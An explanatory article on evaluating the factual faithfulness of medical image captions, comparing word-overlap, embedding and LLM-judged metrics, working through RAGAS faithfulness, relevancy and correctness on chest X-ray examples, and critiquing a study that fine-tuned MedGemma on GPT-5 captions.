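# Measuring the Factual Faithfulness of Medical Image Captions with RAGAS and Other LLM-Judged Metrics

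## What does it mean for a medical image caption to be faithful?

A medical image caption is a short free-text description of what an X-ray, a scan, a retinal photograph or a picture of a skin lesion shows. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen et al., 2025) tested AI models on ROCOv2, a public collection of 79,789 radiological images with captions, and gave the models sample captions to imitate. One sample reads "A giant retroperitoneal tumor." A longer one describes the fused joints and surgical plating and screws in a pelvic X-ray, but it also says that the patient is a 30-year-old woman with Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, and neither her exact age nor the syndrome can be read from the image.

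A full radiology report is longer than a caption and serves more purposes. It usually has a Findings section, which describes what the radiologist saw, and an Impression, which summarises and ranks what matters clinically (Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah, 2025, *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*). The Impression may also draw on the patient's history and the referring doctor's question, so *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes it from scoring. Reports also contain administrative notes, such as "called the nurse", an example given in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal, 2024). Much of the research on scoring uses reports, especially chest X-ray reports, and its lessons mostly apply to captions, though one wrong word is a far larger part of a ten-word caption than of a page of text.

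Captions come from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers. A language model then takes those numbers and an instruction, such as "describe the findings", and writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. MedGemma, an open medical model, joins MedSigLIP, an encoder tuned on medical images, to the Gemma 3 language model. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the instruction and the words so far. This procedure does not check the finished sentence against the image. The model may write "No pneumothorax" because the image supports it or because chest reports so often contain it, and a reader can't tell which from the caption alone.

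### Three things a caption can agree with

*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes consistency with the input from correctness about the world. A summary, for example, is faithful in the first sense if the document supports it. The paper places image captioning under consistency, with the image as the input. Strictly, then, a caption is faithful if the image supports every claim in it. But checking that takes a competent reader of the image, so many studies compare the caption with a text instead. The text may be a reference text, which the study treats as the correct description, or a context, which is whatever material a system supplied to the model. RAGAS, a software library for scoring systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the context.

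These tests can give different results. For example, an X-ray might show an enlarged heart and a small left pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). A model writes, "Small left pleural effusion and an enlarged heart." Both claims are true of the image. The radiologist's text for the same X-ray reads, "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. No rib fracture." (A pneumothorax is air in the same space.) The radiologist left out the heart, perhaps because earlier X-rays had already shown it, so this reference text supports only the effusion claim. If the context is a referral letter about a patient with a long-standing enlarged heart and new breathlessness, only the heart claim has support.

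A caption can also agree fully with the reference text and be wrong about the patient. This happens if, for example, a second model wrote the reference text and placed a left-sided effusion on the right, and the caption makes the same mistake.

Li and colleagues also distinguish content that the source contradicts from content that it neither supports nor contradicts. The enlarged heart is in the second group, because the radiologist's text neither mentions it nor rules it out. Such unsupported content is often true. In research on text summaries that Li and colleagues review, more than half of the unsupported names and things that models added were factual. A caption can therefore score low against a reference text because the caption is false or because the text is brief.

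Some studies combine two of the tests. Lee, Abdul Halim and Goh (2025), in *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs*, wanted captions that could serve as search queries for Malaysian clinical guidelines. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 describe each image, then used that description as both the context and the reference text when scoring MedGemma's captions with RAGAS. A high score is therefore evidence that a caption matches the image only to the extent that GPT-5 described the image accurately.

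*RadRef* (2026), a score that needs no reference text, comes closer to measuring agreement with the image. It checks a report against a set of beliefs, drawn from the image, about which findings are present. In one chest X-ray case, the radiologist's report mentioned a pleural effusion, which the beliefs supported. MAIRA-2, a report-writing model, left out the effusion and added a widening of the mediastinum, the middle part of the chest, for which the belief was low. The radiologist's report scored +0.20 and MAIRA-2's scored +0.04. Yet the radiologist had hedged, writing of pleural thickening that "may be due to a small pleural effusion". Agreement with the image is the kind of faithfulness that matters most for the patient, but it's the hardest to establish because even experts are sometimes unsure what the image shows.

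### Counting claims

If we split each text into claims, short assertions that are each true or false, we can put numbers on agreement. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that the reference text supports. Recall is the share of the reference text's claims that the caption contains. F1 combines them in a way that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

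In the example, the radiologist's text supports one of the caption's two claims, so precision is 1/2. The caption contains one of the radiologist's three claims, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. Unsupported claims lower precision, and omissions lower recall. RAGAS faithfulness is precision measured against the context instead of the reference text, so a caption that makes one safe claim and omits everything else can score a perfect 1.

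### Why shared words mislead

Older scores compare words rather than claims. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference text. It usually does this for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the results and penalises very short candidates. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, emphasises recall, the share of the reference text's n-grams that the candidate contains. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order.

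"A pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" contradict each other but share two of their three words, so single-word precision and recall are both 0.67. The longest shared sequence, "pleural effusion", also gives 0.67. "Fluid around the lung" means nearly the same as the first phrase but scores 0 against it because they share no words. *RadSight* (2026) raises the same problem with "heart enlargement" and "cardiomegaly", two names for one finding.

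Dawidowicz and colleagues tested whether BLEU reflects clinical meaning by editing real chest X-ray reports. BLEU on single words was 0.98 both when they changed one word that gave a finding's location, for instance by swapping left and right, and when they blanked out a word like "the". It was 0.76 when they deleted a sentence that described disease and 0.75 when they deleted an insignificant sentence. They also paired 207 reports without abnormalities with one standard normal report. Every pair had the same clinical meaning, but BLEU on runs of up to four words averaged only 0.15.

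In a harsher test, *RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite 847 radiology texts twice, once with the same meaning and once with the opposite meaning, and measured how often each score was higher for the same-meaning version. This happened in 11.9% of cases for BLEU and 11.7% for ROUGE-L. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 599 cases, after removing faulty rewrites and texts that weren't findings, and got 48.9% for BLEU's four-word version and 47.3% for ROUGE-L, still slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Removing cases can't explain the rise, because BLEU's number of correct cases also rose, from about 101 to 293. The two groups must have prepared the texts or computed the score differently.

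Averaging over many reports does not always remove the problem. For reports on CT scans, *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) compares word-overlap scores with macro-F1, an F1 that counts each type of finding equally. All four correlations were negative, meaning that higher overlap went with lower clinical accuracy. One plausible reason is that a model can score well on overlap by repeating the stock phrases of normal reports.

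### Why similar vectors mislead too

An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes for a word or a text so that items with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors line up:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite.

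*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses embeddings to address the synonym problem. It gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, then pairs the token with its most similar counterpart in the other text. The average similarity over the candidate's tokens is the precision, the average over the reference's tokens is the recall, and F1 combines them as before. This was an advance on BLEU. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore was designed to avoid this kind of mistake.

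BERTScore handles negation poorly. When it compares "no pleural effusion" with "a pleural effusion", it finds close matches for "pleural" and "effusion" and pairs "no" with the most similar token available. It doesn't check whether both phrases could be true of the same patient. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, BERTScore scored the same-meaning rewrite higher in only 14.0% of cases. Dawidowicz and colleagues found that the score was 0.99 when a location word was wrong.

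BERTScore values also bunch together near the top of the scale. *WILSON* (2026) reports values between about 0.83 and 0.89 for text written from pathology slides, and warns that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not negligible in that range. Zhang and colleagues suggested subtracting a baseline, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and rescaling the result. This makes the scores easier to read but does not change how the texts rank.

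Two reports can also be compared by embedding each one whole and taking the cosine similarity. Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) point out in *QureRadEmbed* that a single embedding blends everything in a report, so agreement on size can hide a disagreement about side. The general-purpose embedding model they started from ranked the report with the correct side higher only 66% of the time, and the one with the closer size 52% of the time. After they trained it on such contrasts, it averaged 99.6% across ten attributes in synthetic tests. So embeddings can reflect a wrong side, but an off-the-shelf model's probably won't do so reliably. This matters for RAGAS because its relevancy and correctness scores both use embedding similarity.

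The older scores still have some value. Six radiologists counted the errors in 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports, and BERTScore's ranking of the pairs agreed with theirs at a Kendall's tau of 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. BLEU's four-word version reached 0.35. Reports that share many words tend to share findings, but these scores are unreliable when two texts are nearly identical except for a word that changes the finding.

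### Asking a language model to judge

The newer approach is to have a second language model, the judge, compare the texts. The judge can give an overall grade on a rubric. Hong and colleagues gave their judge the reference caption, the generated caption and a list of medical concepts from the reference. A grade of 3 means essentially the same medical content, 2 means that a good portion of the concepts are right, 1 means superficial overlap, and 0 means irrelevant or contradictory. This single grade has to cover very different errors. In their worked examples, a caption that put a clouded lung on the left rather than the right gets 0. A caption with one nodule in the left lung, where the reference has metastatic nodules in both lungs, gets 2, though either mistake could change a patient's treatment. When three imaging professionals checked the judge, 70% of its grades matched theirs.

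*MedGRPO* (2025) grades medical video captions on five clinical dimensions, each scored from 1 to 5. It reports a correlation of 0.977 with the judgments of ten clinicians, but on only 30 samples.

An overall grade can also barely change when a negation reverses a finding. Pearson and colleagues asked four small open models to rate the similarity of two reports out of ten, first with identical reports and then with reports in which a phrase like "back muscle spasm" had become "no back muscle spasm". Llama 3.1's rating fell from 9.7 to 8.7, the biggest drop of the four, while Llama 2's fell from 8.0 to 7.8. These ratings are in one sense reasonable, because almost everything in the two reports did match. Stronger judges may well do better, but asking about similarity would still be a poor way to check faithfulness.

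The alternative is to check claims one at a time. *Symbal* (2026), a method for finding systematic errors in captions, does this in two forms. In the text-only form, the judge receives a reference caption and one claim, and answers 1 if the claim is accurate and 0 if it isn't. The other form replaces the reference caption with the image. The text-only instructions allow the claim to leave out details, so this check alone measures precision, not recall.

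Yang and colleagues' claim-checking method matches claims in both directions but forbids a match between two claims that can't both be true of the same patient at the same time. "No pleural effusion" and "a pleural effusion" therefore get no credit, whereas word overlap gave the pair 0.67. In their run of the rewriting test, the method scored the same-meaning version higher in 597 of 599 cases. GREEN, a language-model judge that checks for clinical errors, did so in 587.

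The result still depends on how the judge splits the text into claims and how much weight each claim gets. "Both lungs are clear" can be counted as one claim or two. If all claims are weighted equally, a caption with nine correct claims about normal anatomy and one invented tumour has a precision of 0.9.

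## How does RAGAS compute faithfulness, relevancy and correctness?

RAGAS stands for Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a question, then gives the question and the passages to a language model, which writes the answer. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed scores that need only the question, the retrieved context and the answer, because people who build these systems usually don't have a reference text to compare the answer with.

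A captioning study has to match its own material to RAGAS's inputs. The generated caption becomes the answer, and the instruction to the vision-language model, such as "Describe the findings in this chest X-ray", becomes the question. Captioning has no retrieved text to use as the context, so the researchers have to choose one. The text-only scores don't use the image, though RAGAS also has a multimodal version.

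Suppose the reference text for a chest X-ray contains four claims: "Frontal chest radiograph. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Normal heart size." The study also uses this text as the context. Caption A is identical except that it puts the effusion on the right. Caption B omits only the effusion.

### Faithfulness

RAGAS computes faithfulness in two steps, and the judge performs both. It first splits the answer into claims. Under the original prompt, the judge had to write one or more statements from each sentence. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (*Understanding RAGAS's Prompts*, 2025), a Japanese blog post, reproduces the prompts of version 0.3. In that version, the judge must also make each claim understandable by itself and avoid pronouns. In the prompt's example, two sentences about Einstein become four claims, each beginning with his full name. The claims must be understandable by themselves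 because the judge later checks them one by one, and it can't check a claim like "it is small" without knowing what "it" refers to.

The judge also receives the question at this step and may use words from it in the claims. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* reports a test with the question "Does water freeze at 100 degrees?" and the answer "No", in which the judge produced the claim that water does not freeze at 100 degrees. An open instruction like "Describe the findings" contains little that the judge could add to a claim. But if the question is "Is there a left pleural effusion?" and the model answers "Yes, a small one", the judge will probably write a claim that includes the word "left", which the model never wrote.

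In the second step, the judge receives the context and the list of claims. For each claim it writes a reason and then a verdict, 1 if the claim "can be directly inferred" from the context and 0 if it can't. The original prompt likewise asked for a brief explanation before each yes or no. The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness = number of claims the context supports / number of claims in the answer

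The Ragas documentation page *Faithfulness* gives an example in which the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birthday as 14 March 1879. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the date. The context supports only the claim about the place, so faithfulness is 0.5.

A claim gets a verdict of 0 if the context contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In one of the prompt's examples, the context describes a computer science student. The claim that he majors in biology gets 0 because the context contradicts it, and the claim that he has a part-time job gets 0 because the context doesn't mention a job. The judge's written reasons may distinguish the two cases, but the final score doesn't.

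The claim that the student is dedicated gets 1, so the judge may draw easy inferences, but it is unclear how far it should go. In the blog post's trial, the context described Everest as the highest mountain in the world, and the judge gave 0 to the claim that it is the highest in China because the context did not connect Everest with China. That is sensible when the context must justify the answer. Radiology has many harder cases. A report might mention a "blunted left costophrenic angle", meaning that the normally sharp corner at the base of the lung looks filled in. A radiologist would often suspect an effusion, but scarring can look the same. The prompt has no rule for such cases, so the score depends on the judge's medical knowledge and on how strictly it interprets "directly".

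The context supports three of the four claims in caption A, so its faithfulness is 0.75. Caption B is caption A with the incorrect sentence deleted, which raises faithfulness to 1.00 because the context supports all three remaining claims.

Faithfulness measures precision but not recall. If the context supports s of n claims, deleting an unsupported claim changes the score from s/n to s/(n − 1), which is higher whenever s is above zero. A captioning model can therefore raise its faithfulness by writing less, if it drops the claims it is least likely to get right. This is less of a problem in question answering, where a short answer may be enough, but a caption that omits the only abnormality does not serve its main purpose.

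Caption A's score can depend on how the judge splits the text into claims. Suppose it turns "small right pleural effusion" into three claims: there is a pleural effusion, it is small, and it is on the right. Caption A then has six claims, five of them supported, and scores 0.83. If caption A were one long sentence and the judge kept it as a single claim, the wrong side would make the whole claim unsupported and the score would be 0. Both splits follow the prompt's instruction to produce "one or more" claims per sentence.

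RAGAS can also produce the verdicts with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small open classifier that the company Vectara trained to detect hallucinations (unsupported content in generated text). The classifier replaces the judge only in this second step, so differences in how the text is split remain.

### Answer relevancy

To compute relevancy, the judge works backwards from the answer to the question. It receives the answer alone and writes a question that the answer would fit. By default RAGAS collects three such questions, computes an embedding for each, and averages their cosine similarities to the real question:

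relevancy = (1/N) × [cos(g₁, q) + ... + cos(g_N, q)]

Here q is the embedding of the real question, g₁ to g_N are the embeddings of the generated ones, and N is 3 by default. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* bases the metric on the idea that a reader could probably reconstruct the question from an answer that addresses it properly. Its example is a question about where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, so it should score lower than an answer that also names Paris.

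This calculation uses neither the context nor the reference text, and Es and colleagues state that it doesn't take factuality into account. The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. In the documentation's example, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" completely answers the question "When was the first super bowl?" but has a relevancy score of 0.917.

For caption A, the judge might generate "What does this frontal chest radiograph show?", and it would probably generate the same question from a caption with the effusion on the correct side. Even if the question mentioned the side, as in "What else does the X-ray show besides a small right pleural effusion?", correcting the side would barely change the score. The instruction "Describe the findings in this chest X-ray" doesn't mention a side, so there is little reason for "right" to be further from it than "left".

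Caption B should score about equally well. The short answer about France scored lower because it answered only one of the question's two parts. An open instruction doesn't list the findings it expects, so leaving out the effusion doesn't make the generated questions obviously different from the real one. Relevancy is probably enough to distinguish a chest X-ray caption from a paragraph about skin care, but it's close to useless for distinguishing a correct caption from a wrong one.

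The relevancy score also depends on how the captioning prompt is worded. The judge generates questions, but captioning prompts are often commands, and the embedding of "Describe this image" may be quite far from that of "What does this chest radiograph show?" Rewording the prompt after the captions were written could change every relevancy score.

Version 0.3 adds a rule about evasive answers. Each time the judge generates a question, it must also mark whether the answer is "noncommittal", which the prompt defines as evasive, vague or ambiguous, with "I don't know" as an example. The source code in *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* sets the score to 0 if every generated output carries this mark, and otherwise leaves the average similarity unchanged. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* documents a separate implementation with the same rule.

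The original prompt asked the judge only for a question, so, as the blog post explains, an uninformative answer would get a high score if it repeated the question. For example, "I don't know whether Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan" contains nearly the whole question, and the judge could reconstruct it almost perfectly.

The rule makes sense for a chatbot that dodges questions, but it can give a zero to a caption that is appropriately cautious. Suppose an X-ray is blurred and the caption reads, "Poor view of the left lung base. Possible small effusion." The three generated questions have an average similarity of 0.80. The score stays at 0.80 if the judge marks the caption as noncommittal twice, but drops to 0 if it does so all three times. If each mark is independent and has probability p, the chance of a zero is p³, which is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and 73% when p is 0.9, so the same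 caption could score 0.80 in one run and 0 in the next.

A caption that confidently describes a large effusion that isn't there is unlikely to trigger this penalty. One hedge in a long, otherwise definite caption probably won't trigger it either. The captions most at risk are short ones that mainly express doubt, including those in which a model correctly declines to describe an unreadable image. If the penalty lowers 5 captions out of 100 from 0.80 to 0, the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.76, which could reverse the order of two similar models.

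### Answer correctness

Es and colleagues did not include answer correctness in their 2023 paper. The library offers it for cases where a reference text exists. RAGAS splits both the answer and the reference text into claims, and the judge sorts them into three groups. True positives (TP) are claims in the answer that the reference text supports. False positives (FP) are claims in the answer that it doesn't support. False negatives (FN) are claims in the reference text that the answer lacks. The claim part of the score is

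F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

This is the earlier F1 written in counts, with precision as TP/(TP + FP) and recall as TP/(TP + FN).

In an example from Ragas' *Answer correctness*, the reference text gives Einstein's birth as 1879 in Germany, and the answer gives it as 1879 in Spain. The year is a true positive. The wrong country counts as two errors, because Spain is a false positive (a wrong claim) and Germany is a false negative (a missing claim). F1 is therefore 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.5.

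Caption A likewise has three true positives, with "right effusion" as a false positive and "left effusion" as a false negative, so its F1 is 3/4, or 0.75. Caption B has three true positives, no false positives and one false negative, so its F1 is 3/3.5, or 0.857. Unlike faithfulness, F1 penalises the omission, but less than it penalises the wrong side.

The prompt's worked example sorts claims inconsistently. It concerns the sun, with two claims in the answer and five in the reference text. The example counts "The primary function of the sun is to provide light to the solar system" as a true positive because the reference text somewhat supports it. It then lists all five reference claims as false negatives, including the claim about heat and light that provided the support. True positives and false negatives therefore add up to six, although the reference text has only five claims. F1 is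 0.25, but it would be 0.29 if the claim about heat and light had counted as found.

Captions often contain partial matches like this. If the reference text has "small left pleural effusion" and the caption has only "pleural effusion", a judge that follows the example may count both a true positive and a false negative for the same finding. Another judge may count only the true positive, and the instructions don't specify which is right.

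The other part of answer correctness is the similarity between the two whole texts. Ragas' *Semantic similarity* describes this as the work of a cross-encoder, a model that reads both texts together. But in the library's technical reference, Ragas' *Metrics*, the cross-encoder option is off by default, and RAGAS compares separate embeddings instead. The default weights are 0.75 for the claims and 0.25 for similarity:

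correctness = 0.75 × F1 + 0.25 × similarity

Similarity can lower the score even when the facts agree. The documentation compares two sentences about the first Super Bowl that differ only in "Jan" and "January", and reports a correctness of 0.95. If the judge matched the claims perfectly, the similarity must have been about 0.80, and the abbreviation lowered the score by 0.05. High similarity can also raise the score of a bad caption. A caption that got every claim wrong but used nearly the same words as the reference text, with a similarity of 0.95, would still score 0.24.

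### The captions side by side

The table uses an assumed similarity of 0.95 for every caption. It also includes a caption C, which contains the whole reference text plus a false claim of a mass in the right lung.

| | Caption A: effusion on the wrong side | Caption B: effusion left out | Caption C: invented mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims / all claims | 3/4 | 3/3 | 4/5 |
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
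| TP, FP, FN | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 1 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Claim F1 | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.889 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For caption A, correctness is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.80. The similarity of 0.95 is an assumption, and real embeddings would give each caption a slightly different value. These differences are unlikely to change the order of A and B, because A's similarity would have to be higher by 0.32 to equal B's score, and the captions share most of their words.

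Faithfulness ranks caption B first, while correctness ranks caption C first. A clinician might disagree with both rankings. Caption B reads like a normal X-ray, so a reader could miss the patient's effusion. Caption C could lead to a CT scan for a tumour that isn't there. Caption A at least alerts the reader to an effusion, though on the wrong side. Which error is worst depends on the patient, but RAGAS doesn't account for this and gives "frontal chest radiograph" the same weight as "small left pleural effusion".

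One setting changes the balance a little. The current technical reference lists a parameter called beta for answer correctness. In the general form of F1,

F_beta = (1 + beta²) × precision × recall / (beta² × precision + recall)

a beta above 1 gives recall more weight. The default is 1, which gives ordinary F1. With a beta of 2, caption B's claim score falls from 0.857 to 0.789 because it has an omission. Caption A stays at 0.75, since its precision and recall are equal. But caption C rises to 0.952, because the invented mass now costs less. Researchers can use beta to make omissions count more than additions, but they can't use it to make a tumour count more than a description of the view.

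### Differences between versions

Two studies that both report "RAGAS scores" may have calculated them differently. Es and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge and an older OpenAI embedding model, while the current documentation's examples use GPT-4o mini and a newer embedding model. Ragas' references for versions 0.1 and 0.2, both titled *Metrics*, list a separate tool for cutting the answer into sentences before the judge splits them into claims. The current settings for faithfulness and correctness don't include this tool. The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the three generated questions are the same in all of these references.

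Metric names also change between Ragas versions. Answer relevancy was "AnswerRelevancy" in version 0.1 and "ResponseRelevancy" in version 0.2, and the library's newer interface uses "AnswerRelevancy" again. Ragas plans to deprecate the older interface in version 0.4 and remove it in version 1.0. The name "context recall" is especially easy to misread. The metric measures how much of the reference text the context supports. It doesn't use the generated caption as an input, so a high score isn't evidence that the caption is complete.

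The most important addition for captioning is factual correctness, already documented for version 0.2.0 in an early edition of Ragas' *Factual Correctness*. It compares the claims in an answer with those in a reference text, using neither embedding similarity nor the question. The user can choose precision, recall or F1 (the default). In the current edition's example, the answer gives the Eiffel Tower's location and the reference text gives its location and height, so precision is 1.0 and F1 is 0.67.

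If the judge splits the texts as before, captions A and B again get F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.857. Recall is 0.75 for both because each lacks the claim about a left effusion. Precision equals faithfulness, at 0.75 for A and 1.00 for B, because this study used one text as both context and reference. Reporting precision and recall separately would show that caption B's problem is an omission, which F1 alone cannot show.

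Factual correctness has two settings that control how text is split into claims. Atomicity determines how small the claims are. A sentence about Einstein's nationality, his theory of relativity and his work on quantum mechanics stays as one claim at low atomicity and becomes three at high atomicity. Coverage determines how much detail the claims keep. In the documentation's example of low coverage, a sentence about Marie Curie becomes "Marie Curie was a physicist" and "Marie Curie conducted research on radioactivity", which leaves out her nationalities and her work as a chemist.

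Both settings are low by default, which is risky for medical text. If the judge reduced "small left pleural effusion" in the reference text to "pleural effusion" and did the same with the right-sided effusion in caption A, the two would match and caption A would score a perfect 1. The judge might keep the side, but low coverage allows it to drop such details, even though the side is what makes caption A wrong. Ragas recommends high atomicity and high coverage for detailed analysis, and a study of medical captions should use both.

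### The original test on Wikipedia

Es and colleagues checked their scores against human judgment on a dataset called WikiEval. They chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page's introduction and then answered it using that introduction as context. Two people fluent in English judged faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance, and settled disagreements by discussion. (RAGAS computes context relevance as the share of context sentences that the LLM judge picks out as useful for answering the question.) Before discussion, the two people agreed about 95% of the time on faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% on answer relevance.

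In the test, annotators chose between pairs of options. For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered each question a second time without the context, and the annotators picked the more faithful answer. For answer relevance, ChatGPT wrote a deliberately incomplete answer as the alternative. For context relevance, the researchers padded the context with sentences from pages that linked to the original. They then counted how often RAGAS gave the higher score to the option that people preferred. For comparison, they ran two simpler methods, in which ChatGPT either scored each option from 0 to 10 or picked the better one directly.

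| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT direct choice | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Guessing would give 0.50 on average. On faithfulness, RAGAS did far better than either alternative, which is good evidence that checking claims one at a time helped a judge of that generation. The evidence for its advantage on context relevance is weaker. With 50 pairs, a score of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.81, so the lead over 0.63 could be chance. Es and colleagues found that ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts.

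But the faithfulness comparison was easy. The questions concerned events that were probably missing from ChatGPT's training data. Without the Wikipedia text, ChatGPT had to guess, rely on older information or reply that it didn't have the answer. With the text, it could copy the facts. The two answers would often have differed in several names, dates or events, so a fairly crude judge could identify the one that matched the page much better. Caption A is harder to judge because it differs from a correct caption by one word.

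A pairwise test also checks only which answer scores higher. A judge that always gave the better answer 0.6 and the worse one 0.5 would reach perfect agreement, even if the better answer contained no errors. The result of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that 95% of the judge's verdicts on individual claims were right, or that a quarter of an answer's claims are false when its faithfulness score is 0.75.

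The result for answer relevance is perhaps more informative for captions, since a deliberately incomplete answer resembles a caption with an omission. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer the annotators preferred in 78% of pairs, and Es and colleagues attribute the misses largely to subtle differences between the answers. However, those questions were specific, so a gap in the answer was more likely to affect the score than it would be with a prompt like "Describe the findings". WikiEval also contained no medical text, and the 2023 experiments did not test answer correctness.

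## What did RAGAS measure when it was applied to MedGemma's captions?

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues applied RAGAS, which had been used to judge written answers, to captions of medical images. They work at Qmed Asia, whose service AskCPG answers clinicians' questions from Malaysia's clinical practice guidelines. AskCPG searches the guidelines with text, so it needs a caption before it can use an image. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma to write these captions by training it further on a small, specialised dataset. They then used RAGAS to test whether the captions had become more factual.

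### GPT-5 as teacher and as reference

Detailed captions for medical images are scarce, so Lee and colleagues used knowledge distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from examples written by a large "teacher" model, in this case GPT-5. The images came from three public collections that already had diagnostic labels. APTOS 2019 has retinal photographs in five grades of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. HAM10000 has magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven categories. The third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, has chest X-rays labelled as normal or with 14 kinds of abnormality.

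For each image, GPT-5 wrote a class label and a description with four parts: the image type, the body part, the key findings and their clinical significance. The prompt told it not to give advice on managing the patient. Lee and colleagues kept the result only if GPT-5's label exactly matched the collection's label, and they continued until each class had enough examples. This gave them 1,676 pairs: 500 retinal, 676 skin and 500 chest. They dropped five of the 15 chest classes because too few of GPT-5's labels were right. They used 1,173 pairs for training, 335 for validation and 168 for testing.

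MedGemma was given an image and a general request to interpret it, and was trained to predict each successive token of GPT-5's output. The headings and stock phrases in that output counted the same as the findings.

RAGAS then used GPT-5's descriptions of the test images as both context and reference text. Lee and colleagues write that this assesses how well the model learned to "replicate the factual content and style of the teacher model". That description of the set-up is accurate, and more modest than their later conclusions about hallucination.

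The MedGemma researchers call their use of RAGAS novel, and theirs may still be the only study that scores medical image captions this way. Medical uses of RAGAS for text can keep the context separate from the reference text. *GastroBot*, a paper on a Chinese chatbot for gastrointestinal disease, describes the contexts as retrieved documents and the reference texts as answers provided by humans. In the MedGemma study, one machine-written text serves as both context and reference, so a rise in correctness does not independently confirm a rise in faithfulness.

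### The scores before and after fine-tuning

| Images | MedGemma | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Answer correctness | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (50) | Original | 0.2996 | 0.4426 | 0.4136 | 0.5200 |
| Retina (50) | Fine-tuned | 0.5662 | 0.4533 | 0.6213 | 0.6200 |
| Skin (68) | Original | 0.3166 | 0.3800 | 0.2836 | 0.0882 |
| Skin (68) | Fine-tuned | 0.4467 | 0.4833 | 0.5605 | 0.4265 |
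| Chest (50) | Original | 0.3970 | 0.4890 | 0.4643 | 0.4200 |
| Chest (50) | Fine-tuned | 0.5331 | 0.5563 | 0.5774 | 0.5200 |

Every score rose after fine-tuning, with retinal faithfulness up by 89% and skin correctness by 98%. But the fine-tuned scores are still low if read as measures of factual accuracy. GPT-5's description did not support 55% of the claims in the average fine-tuned skin caption. Some of those claims may well have been true, since GPT-5 could have left them out of its description.

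Lee and colleagues name the version of the library, 0.3.6, but not the judge, the embedding model or the question. The library uses default models if the user doesn't choose any, according to Ragas' *Evaluation*, and Ragas' *LLMs* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the default judge. So an OpenAI model may have judged how well MedGemma matched another OpenAI model.

The missing question matters most for answer relevancy. The relevancy scores are all below 0.56, perhaps because the question was a command such as "Interpret this image", or because evasive answers score zero. A mean of 0.44 could come from captions that all score about 0.44, or from half of them scoring 0.88 and the other half 0. The second is a real possibility because Lee and colleagues wanted captions that express uncertainty, which might be judged evasive.

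### Did hallucination fall?

Lee and colleagues conclude from the retinal result that fine-tuning was "highly effective at reducing model 'hallucinations'". But faithfulness could have risen this much without any improvement in how MedGemma reads images.

Suppose the original model's caption for a retinal photograph makes ten claims. Three match GPT-5's description: the image is a colour photograph, it shows the retina, and there are haemorrhages. Two are false findings, and five are general advice, such as that people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. GPT-5's description contains no advice, so those five claims count as unsupported and faithfulness is 3/10, or 0.30. Fine-tuning on GPT-5's captions then teaches the model to leave out the advice. The new caption makes the other five claims, including the two false findings, and its faithfulness is 3/5, or 0.60. The measured rise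 was about as large, from 0.30 to 0.57. The paper prints no captions, so readers can't tell how much of that rise came from leaving out advice.

The captions may have differed in style at the start. In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the post-trained MedGemma wrote X-ray reports in the style of Gemma 3. The developers tested report writing on an earlier, pretrained version because scores like RadGraph F1 are sensitive to style. RadGraph F1 compares the findings and relations that software extracts from two reports. Lee and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version, which probably wrote in Gemma 3's style too.

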